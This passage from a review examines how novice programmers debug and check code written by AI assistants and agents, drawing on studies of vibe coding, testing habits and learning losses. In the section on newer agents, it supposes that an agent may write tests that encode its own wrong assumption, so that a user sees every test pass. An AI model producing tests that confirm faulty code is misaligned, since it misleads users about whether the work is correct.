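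Participants took an average of 24 minutes 41 seconds to write a program alone and 14 minutes 31 seconds with the assistant, so they saved about ten minutes and then lost about 30 seconds searching for the fault. However, they missed 20% of the planted faults in the assistant's code, compared with 11.5% in their own, and a missed fault can waste much more than 30 seconds.

Memory explains part of the advantage. Participants said they recognised 59.3% of the faults they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34.3% in the code produced with the assistant. The experiment favours one's own code more than ordinary debugging does, because participants had written a correct program that someone else then changed, so anything that differed from their memory was suspicious. In ordinary debugging, a student who mistakenly wrote `>` in `passing_mean` remembers writing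 it, which doesn't help them notice the fault and may even reassure them. Some participants also said that the mistakes they made while writing the program taught them where it was likely to go wrong, a benefit that would carry over to ordinary debugging.

In an exploratory analysis, participants took longer to find each fault if more of the final program came directly from the assistant or if they had copied more of the task description into their prompts, and especially long if both were true. Similarly, Balepur and colleagues found that people who pasted the task criteria into their agent understood their code less well than people who translated the criteria into programming terms, although the two groups had scored about the same on the earlier quiz.

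Qwen3-32B was also weak enough that people had to stay involved. It failed all ten first attempts at one of the three tasks when Oertel and colleagues gave it only the task description, so participants who had the assistant for that task had to give it more information or work on the code themselves. Current models would probably solve such a task immediately. Oertel and colleagues suggest that people might find a stronger model's code harder to understand later, because they would have less reason to work on it, or easier, if it came closer to what they expected.

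## Checking the fix, and debugging programs whose code is never read

After repairing a program, someone has to check whether the repair worked. Checking is most of the debugging left for people who build software by prompting an agent and never read the code. They try the program, notice that something is wrong, ask for a fix and try again.

### A repair that passes the reported test

Suppose a student has the assistant's two-line version of `passing_mean`. The student reports that, with a cutoff of 50, it returns 46.7 for the scores 40, 60 and 80 when it should return 70. The assistant replies with this repair:

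```python
def passing_mean(scores, cutoff):
    passing = [s for s in scores if s > cutoff]
    return sum(passing) / len(passing)
```

The function now returns 70, so the failure the student reported is gone. But for the scores 50 and 60 it returns 60 instead of 55, because it still leaves out a score equal to the cutoff.

Trying a few more lists probably won't reveal this fault. Suppose each test uses three whole-number scores, with every number from 0 to 100 equally likely. A test exposes the fault only if at least one score is exactly 50. Each score has a 100/101 chance of not being 50, so the chance that n tests expose the fault is 1 − (100/101)³ⁿ.

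| Tests | Chance of exposing the fault |
|---|---|
| 1 random test | 3% |
| 10 random tests | 26% |
| 24 random tests | 51% |
| 100 random tests | 95% |
| 1 test that includes a 50 on purpose | 100% |

(About one random test in eight would crash because no score is above the cutoff, but that is a separate problem.)

Real students don't choose scores at random, and they may well try a round number like 50. Even then, they might not notice the failure, because 60, unlike the original 46.7, is a plausible mean. To see that it is wrong, a student has to work out that the answer should be 55, preferably before running the function.

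Some checks don't require knowing the right answer. Adding a score below the cutoff should never change the result, so if 60 and 80 give 70, then 40, 60 and 80 must also give 70. The student's original faulty version fails this check, but the repaired one passes, so the strict comparison again goes unnoticed.

These checks require no knowledge of Python. A CS1 student who has never seen a list built inside square brackets can still type in 50 and 60.

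### Early evidence on whether novices check

The first studies of how novices check AI-written code used models that made many more mistakes than current ones. *How Novices Use LLM-Based Code Generators to Solve CS1 Coding Tasks* (Kazemitabaar, Ericson and colleagues, 2023) analysed the logs of 33 learners aged 10 to 17 who were learning Python with a code generator based on OpenAI's Codex. The learners used the generator 1,666 times and ran the generated code after 60% of those uses.

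After the other 485 uses, learners did not run the code. Often they deleted it or generated the next part of the program before running anything. They submitted generated code without running it only 63 times, or after about 4% of all uses. *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding* (Geng, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) gives this figure as 13%, which is its share of those 485 uses.

Running a program isn't always enough to check it, either. One task was to generate a random number and count its digits. The generated code printed only the count, so a learner who saw a 3 couldn't tell whether it was right. Two of the 11 learners who had pasted in the task description correctly added code to check the result, compared with five of the seven who had written some code themselves before using Codex. The numbers are small, and more capable learners may have been more likely to start by themselves,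 but the second group also had more reason to know that the program didn't print the number itself.

Amoozadeh, Nam and colleagues (2024), in *Student-AI Interaction*, observed 15 CS1 students who could use GPT-3.5 for three Python tasks. Few of them verified their solutions, and most did not run their programs often. After 18 of 60 prompts, students accepted the whole reply with no visible sign of evaluating it. They completed 29 solutions with the model's help, of which 19 were correct, and 11 without it, of which 8 were correct. Students chose when to use the model, so this isn't a fair test of whether it helped. But ten wrong solutions with the model's help is a lot, given that students could have checked their results against the example inputs and outputs on the task sheet.

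A current model would solve nearly all of these exercises on the first attempt, so students with the same habits would now hand in mostly correct programs.

### When working code hides a lack of understanding

Novices can also misjudge how well they understand a program that works. In *The Widening Gap*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) watched 21 students in a first C++ course solve one exercise with Copilot and ChatGPT, and tracked where they looked on the screen. The program had to read numbers until the user entered zero, then report whether more of them were positive or negative.

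Nine of the ten students who struggled still ended up with a working program, and Prather and colleagues judged that most of the ten thought they understood more than they did. One said, "I use ChatGPT more like a personal tutor than an answer solver." The student then copied in ChatGPT's code, couldn't follow it and asked the researcher how a loop stops. After the student made several more requests to ChatGPT, the program passed every test.

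An earlier group of 31 students had tried the same exercise without AI. Eleven didn't finish in time, and all 11 realised that they couldn't solve it. A program that doesn't work is unpleasant but accurate feedback about what a student doesn't know, but a working program reveals much less about the student when an assistant has supplied the missing parts.

Nobody tested the students' understanding afterwards, so the claim about misjudged understanding rests on researchers comparing what students said with what they did. The two groups also had different students in them. The other 11 students in the newer study showed none of these difficulties, and several knew what they wanted to write and ignored suggestions that didn't fit.

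Two of the struggling students had trouble with testing itself. Each example on the problem page contained four numbers, and after Copilot suggested a row of numbered variables, one student wrote a program that accepted exactly four numbers. It worked on the examples, and the student said, "That looks like that's it!" The program then passed one of the 25 tests run by the course's automatic grader.

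The other student pasted in a correct solution from ChatGPT but forgot to compile it, which in C++ means translating the code into a form the computer can run. The old program ran again, endless loop included, and the student searched the new code for a bug that wasn't there. A test can check a repair only if it runs the repaired version. Agents usually make sure that it does, but someone looking at an old browser tab can still test the old version by mistake.

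### Vibe coding

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025 for a way of programming in which he would "forget that the code even exists". He accepted every change without reading it and pasted error messages into the assistant without comment. If that didn't work, he sometimes asked for random changes until the bug went away, which is trial-and-error editing done through an assistant. He considered this acceptable for throwaway weekend projects.

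Karpathy can read the code if he has to. Geng and colleagues wanted to know what students do, so they recruited nine from a CS1 course and ten from an advanced software engineering course at the same university. Most students in the CS1 course have programmed a little before taking it. Each participant had an hour to build a personal budgeting web app while thinking aloud. The app had to let a user set a monthly budget, divide it into categories, enter expenses and compare spending with the plan.

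They used Replit, a website where an agent builds the app and the user sees a working preview (the prototype) instead of the code. The code is available, but users have to open it. Geng and colleagues labelled 1,830 actions:

| Action | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Using or reloading the prototype | 1,164 | 63.6% |
| Writing a prompt | 377 | 20.6% |
| Managing Replit, such as accepting a proposed change | 154 | 8.4% |
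| Reading or editing code or logs | 135 | 7.4% |

Students were willing to test, but 91.7% of their actions on the prototype tested a common case, such as entering an ordinary expense. Only 2.2% tested an edge case, such as a negative number or an empty field. Nobody wrote or ran a unit test, a short piece of code that automatically checks one part of a program.

The students probably knew how to test, since the CS1 course teaches edge cases and requires students to write tests. Four of the nine CS1 students tried at least one edge case, compared with six of the ten advanced students, which is a small difference. Geng and colleagues suggest that some students didn't test edge cases because basic features kept breaking. For example, a student has little reason to test a budget of −100 while the "save" button does nothing.

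Debugging accounted for 61% of the prompts. Students noticed failures and checked repairs by using the prototype, and mostly left the steps in between to Replit. Some still diagnosed problems themselves. One described finding a bug, realising what the problem was, and handing it to the agent to solve "in like 2 seconds".

The two groups differed more in how they described failures. On average, 28.9% of a CS1 student's prompts were debugging requests with little or no useful context, such as "it's still not working", compared with 8.4% for an advanced student. Seven of the ten advanced students referred to specific code in a prompt, for example by asking whether a particular line passed on the right data, but only one of the nine CS1 students did. Nine advanced students read some code during the session, compared with four CS1 students.

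A student can write a better prompt than "it's still not working" without reading any code. For example, "I entered 20 for food, and the food total stayed at 0" describes a failure precisely using only what is on the screen. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore come from how they report what they see, and reporting is probably easier to teach than reading a large program.

Four students, two from each course, gave up on their app and had the agent build a new one. Three wanted to simplify their requests. One of the three had asked Replit to do "way too many things" and could no longer tell what was causing which problem. The fourth asked for a different web framework that seemed simpler and more familiar.

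Restarting is a reasonable way to remove a fault that nobody can find, especially if the code took a few minutes to generate and the user never understood it. But it discards everything the user has already checked, so a feature that worked in the old version needs testing again in the new one.

These figures count actions, not time, so students may have spent more than 7.4% of the hour on code. Five minutes reading a file and a quick click through a form each count as one action. The participants were volunteers using one tool designed to keep code out of sight. Geng and colleagues studied how students worked and didn't assess the quality of the finished apps, so their results don't show how many faults the missing edge cases would have exposed.

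### Experienced developers still look at the code

Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, analysed more than eight hours of video from spring 2025, in which four experienced developers built software and described their work as vibe coding. All four looked at the code, though often very briefly, and one accepted a large set of changes within two seconds. The developers scanned the coloured markings for added and deleted lines, looked for the function names they expected, and read more closely when something seemed odd.

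When something failed, they often went back to ordinary debugging. One developer read the error message, formed a hypothesis about the cause, checked it in the browser or the code, and then told the assistant exactly what to change. Another got a blank page and immediately opened the browser's console, a panel that lists errors the page itself doesn't show. A beginner who doesn't know about the console may be unable to tell the assistant anything more than "the page is blank".

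The developers also handed whole problems to the assistant. One asked it to find and fix an issue, and another refused to fix an error by hand because that would go against Karpathy's description. One said he could test a new piece of code but would "just wing it". The developers were performing for an audience, which probably affected how they worked.

The four developers in the videos read code when they needed to, which is a good reason not to treat experts' success with vibe coding as evidence that people can build reliable software without reading code. TW1, the developer who streamed on Twitch, said she would review a change before putting it on her website, and a viewer objected that code review isn't vibe coding. The four developers were working on their own projects, however, so they are not a proper comparison group for the 19 students, who had an assigned task.

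### When students can change only the prompt

Pădurean, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches*, studied a more controlled version of this workflow with more than 900 students in a first C course, using data from 2024 and GPT-4o mini as the model. Students saw a picture of each task with example inputs and outputs, and had to describe the task to the model, which couldn't see the picture. They could read the model's code but not edit it, and the platform ran prepared tests on it.

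The researchers categorized 174 students' accounts of what they did when the code was wrong. Clarifying the prompt was the most common strategy, and many students went back to the picture of the task. Fewer reported studying the failed tests or tracing the code. Some pasted a failed test into the next prompt and left the debugging to the model.

Students were often right to go back to the prompt, because the model had only their description to work from. In the exercise on sorting part of an array, 93% of the unsuccessful first prompts that the researchers examined did not properly explain what the function should do.

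A failed test can still help a student find the gap in the prompt. A student who thinks "average the scores above 50" matches the assignment won't notice the mistake by rereading it. But if the program returns 60 for the scores 50 and 60, when the correct average is 55, the student can see that it left out the 50 and that the prompt should have said "at or above 50". In this study, though, no strategy was clearly linked to solving more problems, and students may not have reported their strategies accurately.

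The platform also told students when their code was wrong. With a budget app in Replit, they had to think of the tests themselves and decide whether each result was right.

### What using a program can reveal

The budget app is useful for seeing how far this kind of testing can go. Suppose it had these faults:

| Fault | What ordinary use shows | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The button for adding an expense does nothing | The expense doesn't appear | Clicking the button |
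| The food total also includes rent | A total that is too high | Adding up the food expenses by hand |
| The app accepts an expense of −20 | Nothing unusual | Entering −20 |
| This month's total includes last month's expenses | Nothing unusual in the first month | Entering expenses from two different months |
| The app doesn't save expenses permanently | Nothing unusual until the user returns | Closing the page and opening it again |

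A user can find all five without reading any code, but ordinary use on the first day reliably exposes only the first. The second produces a number that looks fine unless someone adds up the expenses. To find the last three, the user has to think of a situation that hasn't come up yet.

Reading the code can suggest these situations. Someone who sees `s > cutoff` knows to try a score of 50, and someone who sees that a total adds up every stored expense may wonder what happens next month. A user who sees only the screen has to think of these situations from the task or past experience, or come across them by chance.

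Testing can also reveal faults that are easy to miss when reading code. Many people would read the line `s > cutoff` and think it correct, but a test with 50 and 60 gives the wrong answer. A user who knows what the program is for can therefore catch faults that a better programmer without that knowledge might miss.

Some problems rarely show on the screen. An app may work for one user but mix up the data of two people who use it at the same time, or let a stranger read someone's expenses. Its code may repeat a calculation in six places, so a later change may miss one. When a failure does appear, the screen usually shows only the symptom, so a user who can't read code or logs has to rely on the agent to find the cause.

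### Newer agents and the tests they write

Agents have improved a lot since Geng and colleagues' study, and many now write unit tests without being asked. In *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?*, Hora, Montandon and Petrillo (2026) examined 335 GitHub projects whose creators describe them as vibe-coded and found test files in 52.8% of them. The share was not significantly different in a control group of projects of similar age, language and popularity (57.0%), but it was around 90% in popular projects.

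Tests appear in 18.2% of the projects started in February and March 2025, compared with 72.2% of those started in October and November 2026. Each two-month period covers only about 30 projects on average, so the individual percentages are rough, but the upward trend also appears over longer periods. Nearly half of the projects with tests had them in the first saved version.

Hora and colleagues suggest that agents may be producing the tests as a by-product, though better models or more careful users could also explain the increase. They did not measure how good the tests were or how experienced the creators were. If an agent has assumed that 50 doesn't pass, it may write a test that expects 60 for the scores 50 and 60, and the user will see a report that all the tests passed. Such a project can have dozens of tests even if its creator has never checked anything personally.

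People with little programming experience are probably the most exposed to this. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed vibe coders and found that non-developers more often leave code generation entirely to the AI, while professionals go back and forth with it more and give it more context. People at all experience levels had similar views of the code's quality. The paper suggests this may reflect a shared awareness of the code's limits, but people who can't read the code have much less to base an opinion on.

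Current agents should get the basic features of a budget app working much sooner than Replit did in 2025. Students might use the saved time to try negative amounts and last month's expenses, or they might enter one ordinary expense, see the right total and stop. We can't tell from Geng and colleagues' data which is more likely, because their students spent so much of the hour on features that didn't work. As agents improve, tests of common cases will find fewer faults, and the remaining faults will more often involve cases that nobody mentioned in the prompt. If an agent's first `passing_mean` correctly returns 70 for 40, 60 and 80, the student has no failure to investigate and little reason to try 50.

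## What novices can debug once the assistant is removed

Few studies have let programmers practise with an AI assistant and then tested them without it. The experiment that comes closest to testing debugging used working developers, not beginners.

### Learning a new library with and without AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 people who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program can do other work while it waits for a timer or a file. Each person had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. One was to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and the other was to retrieve records and handle the errors caused by missing ones.

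Everyone had instructions, examples and web search. Half of them, chosen at random, also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and would write a correct solution to either task on request. The researchers told everyone to expect a quiz afterward but to work as fast as possible.

All participants took the quiz without AI. Its 14 questions, worth 27 points in total, covered concepts, what a piece of code does, and what is wrong with faulty code. Participants didn't have to write any code, so the debugging questions tested whether they could find and explain a fault, but not whether they could repair it and check the repair.

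According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the AI users averaged 50% and the group without AI averaged 67%. Its chart shows the second figure nearer 65%, which better matches the paper's gap of 4.15 points out of 27 (15.4%). Either way the gap is large, with the averages about three quarters of a standard deviation apart (d = 0.738). If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the group without AI would outscore a random AI user about 70% of the time.

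A gap this large would be unlikely if AI made no difference (p = 0.010), but its size is very uncertain because each group had only 26 people. A rough 95% interval for d runs from 0.2 (a small effect) to 1.3 (a very large one).

The AI users gained little in return. They finished about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.391). All of them finished both tasks, while four people without AI ran out of time on the second, yet the group without AI still did better on the quiz.

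The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this comparison and call it exploratory. There were only 14 questions across three types, so one unusually hard question could change how the types rank. The overall gap is good evidence that AI users learned less about Trio, but the evidence that debugging suffered most is much weaker.

### Six ways of using the assistant

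The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six patterns:

| Pattern | People | What they did | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation-then-comprehension | 2 | Had the assistant write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 24 min | 86% |
| Hybrid code-explanation | 3 | Asked for code and an explanation together | 24 min | 68% |
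| Conceptual inquiry | 7 | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 22 min | 65% |
| AI delegation | 4 | Had the assistant write everything | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive AI reliance | 4 | Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 22 min | 35% |
| Iterative AI debugging | 4 | Repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or check their code | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. But this compares the better half of the AI users with everyone in the other group, including its weaker half, so it doesn't show that AI does no harm to people who use it well. People also chose how to use the assistant. Someone who understood Trio quickly could get by with asking only about concepts, while someone who was lost had more reason to keep asking for fixes. Anthropic says the analysis doesn't establish that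 the patterns caused the scores.

The "iterative AI debugging" row looks like the loop of fix requests among the Hamburg students, and it has the lowest score and the longest time. AI users who devoted a larger share of their prompts to debugging also tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.41). But the researchers counted only nine debugging prompts in the experiment, compared with 79 asking for explanations and 51 asking for code. The four people in this row sent at least five prompts each, so most of their prompts can't have been counted as debugging. The 24% is an average for four people who struggled, and shouldn't be used as an estimate of how AI debugging affects learning.

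People who typed out the assistant's code took longer than those who pasted it, but their quiz scores were about the same. This is relevant to teachers who tell students to type out the code.

### Did the errors do the teaching?

Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because its members ran into more errors and had to resolve them. The median participant had three errors in the group without AI and one in the group with it. Twelve people finished both tasks without an error, and ten of them had the assistant.

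Here is an example of an error that teaches something about Trio:

```python
async def delayed_hello():
    trio.sleep(2)        # should be: await trio.sleep(2)
    print("Hello")
```

Calling `trio.sleep(2)` only prepares the pause, and `await` is needed to carry it out. Without `await`, the function prints "Hello" immediately, and Python warns that the pause was never awaited. A developer who has to explain this failure can start from the warning, and will probably learn what `await` does. If the assistant writes `await` the first time, the developer can finish the task without thinking about it. The quiz covered the missing `await` error.

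Some of the results fit this explanation. The AI users met far fewer errors specific to Trio, and the seven who asked the assistant only about concepts met many errors, resolved them alone and scored well. But people in the two highest-scoring patterns of AI use started from generated code, so resolving errors may not be the only way to learn. The AI users may also have read less. One admitted to getting "lazy" and not reading the introduction to Trio as closely as usual. To separate these explanations, researchers could plant errors in the generated code of a random half of the AI users and see whether that half does better on the quiz.

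Even if the explanation is right, it may apply less to beginners. Programmers learn from an error only if they work out what caused it. Of the 26 developers without AI, 22 finished both tasks, so they evidently resolved most of their errors, but many of Gale and Sentance's school pupils never got a program right. A CS1 student without AI will certainly meet plenty of errors, but may not learn much from those they can't resolve.

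The benefit may also be narrow. Someone who has fixed a missing `await` will recognise the next one, but that won't help with the strict comparison in `passing_mean`, which produces a wrong answer and no error message.

### Experienced people, tested at once

Anthropic describes the participants as "mostly junior", but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, and only four had one to three years of experience. They were new to Trio but already knew how to program. People without AI scored higher at every level of experience, which gives some reason to expect the same of beginners, but four people are too few to show it.

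Shen and Tamkin also deliberately removed a difficulty that beginners would have had. In a pilot with 20 people, several of those without AI got stuck on ordinary Python, such as formatting text, and only 60% finished in time. The main experiment therefore included syntax hints, so that it would measure learning of Trio. That was sensible for their research question, but a CS1 student's problems are largely with ordinary Python.

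The quiz came right after the tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the gap would still exist a month later. Participants also had no help from a colleague or a teacher, so the results compare using AI with working alone, even though many beginners work with other people.

### Beginners tested on memory and concepts

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) studied people much closer to CS1. The 55 participants were first-year computer science students at the University of New South Wales who were taking the first programming course or had recently finished it. They had 30 minutes to complete three short functions in C. Twenty-nine had ChatGPT with GPT-4.5, and the other 26 had Google with its AI features turned off.

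The ChatGPT users scored 89% on the tasks and the others 69%. Both groups then answered ten open questions about the tasks and the programming involved, without seeing their code. The ChatGPT users scored 41% and the others 53%. Two days later, they answered the same questions online and scored 39% and 52%. Both groups had forgotten very little, so the ChatGPT users seem to have learned less in the first place.

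Students were asked to recall a line of code they had submitted. Immediately after the session, 85% of the students without ChatGPT recalled one accurately, compared with 48% of those with it. After two days, 12 of the 29 ChatGPT users couldn't recall even part of a line, compared with one of the other 26 students.

Memory helps with debugging up to a point. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, people spotted many planted faults because they remembered the earlier code. But a student can debug a forgotten program by rereading it, and a question about the details of a solution favours whoever wrote it. The experiment with ChatGPT shows that students remember less about work they did with it, but doesn't show that they would be worse at finding a fault in a new program.

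The ChatGPT users also spent less time on the tasks, about 16 minutes compared with 24. Bergh and colleagues say they can't tell whether less time or less thought lowered the scores. A course could use the eight minutes saved for another exercise, but the experiment doesn't show whether that would close the gap in scores.

Of the 29 ChatGPT users, 15 pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the solution. The other 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. Separate scores for these 14 would be more relevant to debugging than the average for all 29. Bergh and colleagues recommend that future experiments assign students to different ways of using the tool.

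*Efficiency or Understanding?* (Talandron-Felipe, 2025) describes how students debugged during the practice session. The participants were 30 second-year computing students at a rural state university in the Philippines. They had completed two programming courses, but a test showed that their knowledge was still patchy. Half of them, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT with GPT-4o. They had two hours for three problems. One problem, similar to `passing_mean`, was to drop a student's lowest grade and average the rest.

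The group with ChatGPT and the group without it each produced 45 solutions. With ChatGPT, 39 were completely correct, and the other six missed some requirement but contained no errors. Without it, 28 were completely correct and 11 contained syntax or logic errors. When a program didn't do what it should, students using ChatGPT usually prompted it again. The other students wrote small pieces of code, tested them and debugged by hand.

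After a 15-minute break, everyone repeated a 20-question test of programming concepts from the start of the session. The students who had used ChatGPT improved from 9.20 to 10.87 points on average, and those without it from 9.40 to 12.40. The final scores differ significantly (p = 0.04), but the group without ChatGPT improved by just 1.33 questions more, on a test that the students had seen only hours earlier. The students without ChatGPT clearly practised debugging more, but Talandron-Felipe didn't test whether they got better at it.

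| Experiment | Later test without AI | Had practised with AI | Had practised without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Trio quiz, immediately | 50% | 65–67% |
| Bergh and colleagues | Recall questions, after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Talandron-Felipe | Concept test, after 15 minutes | 54% | 62% |

These gaps are all in the same direction, but other experiments found no loss or even a gain. Bergh and colleagues cite an early study of novices learning Python, in which AI improved their coding and made no significant difference to what they retained, either immediately or a week later. In *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming* (2025), two groups of students took turns using ChatGPT. Their scores on questions about programming concepts did not differ significantly after the first assignment, and the ChatGPT group scored slightly higher after the second (p = 0.0457). Assistants that give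 hints instead of answers have also done better in some trials. The evidence indicates a real risk that students learn less when an assistant does the work, but it doesn't show that using AI always reduces learning.

### Giving up sooner

Debugging often takes several failed attempts, so a student who gives up early will do badly even if they know enough to find the fault. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether people give up sooner after losing an assistant. Their three experiments, with 1,222 participants across them, used fractions and reading passages rather than code.

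Participants first worked through a series of problems, and a randomly chosen group had a GPT-5 assistant that would give the answer if asked. The assistant was then removed without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve. Participants could skip any problem without penalty, and the study counted each skip as giving up.

In the first fractions experiment, people who had lost the assistant skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% for those who had never had it. In the second, which was larger and had better controls, the rates were 10% and 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. People in that experiment who said they had mostly asked the assistant for answers skipped 13%, while those who had asked for hints skipped no more than the group without AI. In the reading experiment, people who had lost the assistant skipped 8%, compared with 1% for those who had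 never had it.

These participants lost nothing by skipping, since their pay didn't depend on their answers. A student whose assignment is due tonight has more reason to keep trying. The results make it plausible that students used to getting a fix within seconds will give up on a difficult bug sooner, but researchers still need to test that with programs.

### Years of practice on Codeforces

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) covers a much longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests and practice, from 2018 to 2025. It distinguishes practising with AI in a substitute mode, where AI does the learner's work, from a complement mode, where the learner does the work and AI explains, gives hints or checks.

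A small model expresses the difference. A learner's unaided skill z depends on practice effort e and AI use a:

z = L(e, a), with L(0, a) = 0

The second part is that AI use without effort produces no skill, however much AI the learner uses. The model also includes the assumption that AI makes a learner's effort more productive. Under these assumptions, which are not findings, two people with the same AI use can end up with very different skills.

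Codeforces doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao infers it from a pattern in the practice records. Users who rely on AI should solve more problems on the first attempt, need fewer attempts per problem, and make fewer quick retries (new submissions within 30 minutes of a failed one). Quick retries should fall partly because more first attempts succeed and partly because people can't quickly debug code they didn't write.

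This last sign is ambiguous, because a good debugger who stops to test a hypothesis before resubmitting will also make fewer quick retries. But in the years before AI, higher-rated users were slightly less likely to show the pattern, so it isn't simply a sign of skill.

The main comparison is between people who had qualified for two elite contests and people who hadn't. Both contests ban AI and are supervised in person.

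| Group | What went with a stronger AI-like pattern |
|---|---|
| 5,283 Codeforces users not on the elite contests' lists | About 18 fewer rating points gained per standard deviation, or 6% of the average gain |
| 1,407 Codeforces users on those lists | No clear difference in rating gains |
| University finalists who began competing after Copilot's launch | Slightly higher team scores without AI, if their practice had shifted further towards the pattern |

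Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds screen out people who let AI replace their practice, so those who remain mostly use AI as a complement. This would explain why the same pattern is associated with slower progress in one group and better results in another. It would also mean that a teacher can't tell from a practice record alone whether a student is learning.

The explanation is plausible, but the data don't show which mode anyone used. The shift towards the pattern doesn't coincide with the release of Copilot or ChatGPT, so part of it may be unrelated to AI. The contrast between the two Codeforces groups also depends partly on who stayed active, and across all users it disappears if the pattern excludes quick retries. Codeforces ratings come from unsupervised contests in which people can use AI, so they don't cleanly measure unaided skill. Even the weaker users in this study were mostly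 far beyond CS1.

### Why there is no figure for students in general

None of these results supports a general estimate such as "AI lowers beginners' debugging ability by 15%". *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) traces the problem to the available data. AI companies' usage records cover millions of conversations but don't show what users can do alone afterwards. Experiments do measure this, but only in particular settings and with about a thousand participants at most.

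Fan writes K₀ for what a person can do unaided before a period of AI use, K₁ for what they can do unaided afterward, and ΔK = K₁ − K₀ for the change. If a student uses an agent to repair `passing_mean`, usage records may show that the function now works, but they don't measure ΔK, which here would be the change in how well the student can debug unfamiliar programs without help.

Fan examined data on 181 university students whose assistant conversations and grades were both available. The students scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than in supervised exams, where they couldn't. This gap doesn't show how AI affected their learning, because assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes.

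A general figure would also depend on how students use AI. Suppose, purely for illustration, that asking for answers lowers a later debugging score by 10 points and asking for explanations raises it by 5. If a share p of students ask for answers and the rest ask for explanations, the average effect is −10p + 5(1 − p):

| Students who ask for answers | Average effect |
|---|---|
| 20% | +2 points |
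| 33% | About 0 |
| 70% | −5.5 points |

The same two effects can produce an average gain or an average loss. Researchers don't have reliable estimates of the size of either effect in CS1 debugging, and studies of prompts show that the same student may ask for a fix at one time and an explanation at another.

The tools also keep changing. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning more than the chat assistant in their experiment did, because agents require even less from the user. That seems likely, but they didn't test one.

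### What a decisive trial would measure

A decisive trial would follow CS1 students for at least a semester and randomly assign them to conditions such as an agent that repairs the code, an assistant that gives only hints, or no AI. All the students would take supervised debugging tests at the start and end of the course and again some months later, without AI and on programs they had never seen.

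A single score for "debugging" would hide too much, so the tests should measure each step separately:

| Step | What the student receives | What the researchers record |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the failure | A program and its assignment, with no hint about whether it works | Whether the student finds an input that gives a wrong answer |
| Explaining it | One failing case | Whether the student names a possible cause and tests it |
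| Locating the fault | The failing case and the correct explanation | Which line the student picks, and how long it takes |
| Repairing it | The faulty line | Whether the repair works without breaking anything else |
| Verifying the repair | A repair that passes the reported case | Whether the student discovers that it is still wrong |

A version of `passing_mean` with the count in the right place but the strict comparison still there would be a good item for the last row. Some programs in the first row should be correct, since otherwise a student could do well by calling everything faulty. Giving students the answers to the earlier steps also lets those who can't find a fault show that they can fix one. Some faults should be of a kind the course didn't cover, to check whether students have learned to debug or just to recognise familiar errors.

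Keeping a group away from AI for months would be difficult. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilots, 35% and about 25% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway. A trial could instead vary how easy AI is to use. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) did this with logic puzzles by randomly varying the cost of asking an AI for help. People asked more often when the cost was low, and they then did worse alone than their performance with AI suggested. A programming course could vary how many requests students get, or make them wait for a reply.

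The researchers would still have to record what students did with the help, because a student can ignore hints or paste in an answer from another chatbot. They would also need to track how long each exercise takes. If students with AI finish sooner, one group of them should spend the saved time on more exercises, since the extra practice might make up for some of what they lose by using AI.

Such a trial would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% threshold, a simple comparison of two groups needs about 16/d² people in each:

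| True effect (d) | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.74, as in the Trio experiment | About 29 |
| 0.2 | About 400 |
| 0.1 | About 1,600 |

Fan recommends planning for effect sizes of 0.1 to 0.2, because effects are likely to be smaller in ordinary courses than in short experiments. Smaller effects take more students to detect, and the number needed rises further because students in the same class tend to resemble each other. A trial of this size could find, for example, that students who practised with an agent repair faults as well as other students once they know which line is faulty, but are much worse at noticing that a program is wrong.

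## Tools and teaching that leave the diagnosis to the novice

Nobody appears to have run such a trial, so teachers who want their students to keep diagnosing bugs themselves have to rely on smaller studies. In the Trio experiment, people who asked the assistant only about concepts scored much higher than those who kept asking for fixes, but they had chosen to work that way. Several tools and lessons are designed to get other students to do the same, usually by withholding the repaired code or by setting exercises that can't be answered with it. They differ in which step of debugging they leave to the student.

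### Forming the hypothesis

*How to Teach Programming in the AI Era?* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes HypoCompass, which reverses the usual roles. The student plays a teaching assistant, and a language model plays beginners who need help with faulty programs.

The student first writes test cases for a problem. Simulated beginners then arrive in a queue, each with a different faulty program. For each program, the student chooses or writes a test case that exposes the failure, then picks an explanation from a list. If the explanation is right, the simulated beginner makes a minimal repair and shows what changed. If it is wrong, the beginner sends a confused reply about how the explanation conflicts with what the code does.

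For `passing_mean`, the list might include "it adds scores below the cutoff to the total" and "it counts scores below the cutoff". A student who picked the first would learn that the total for 40, 60 and 80 is 140, so it can't include the 40.

Students never have to write or repair the program, so they have more time to explain failures. But choosing an explanation is easier than thinking of one, because a student with no idea why the function returns 46.7 may still recognise the cause in a list. The system makes the cause harder to recognise by drawing the incorrect explanations from other faulty programs that behave very similarly.

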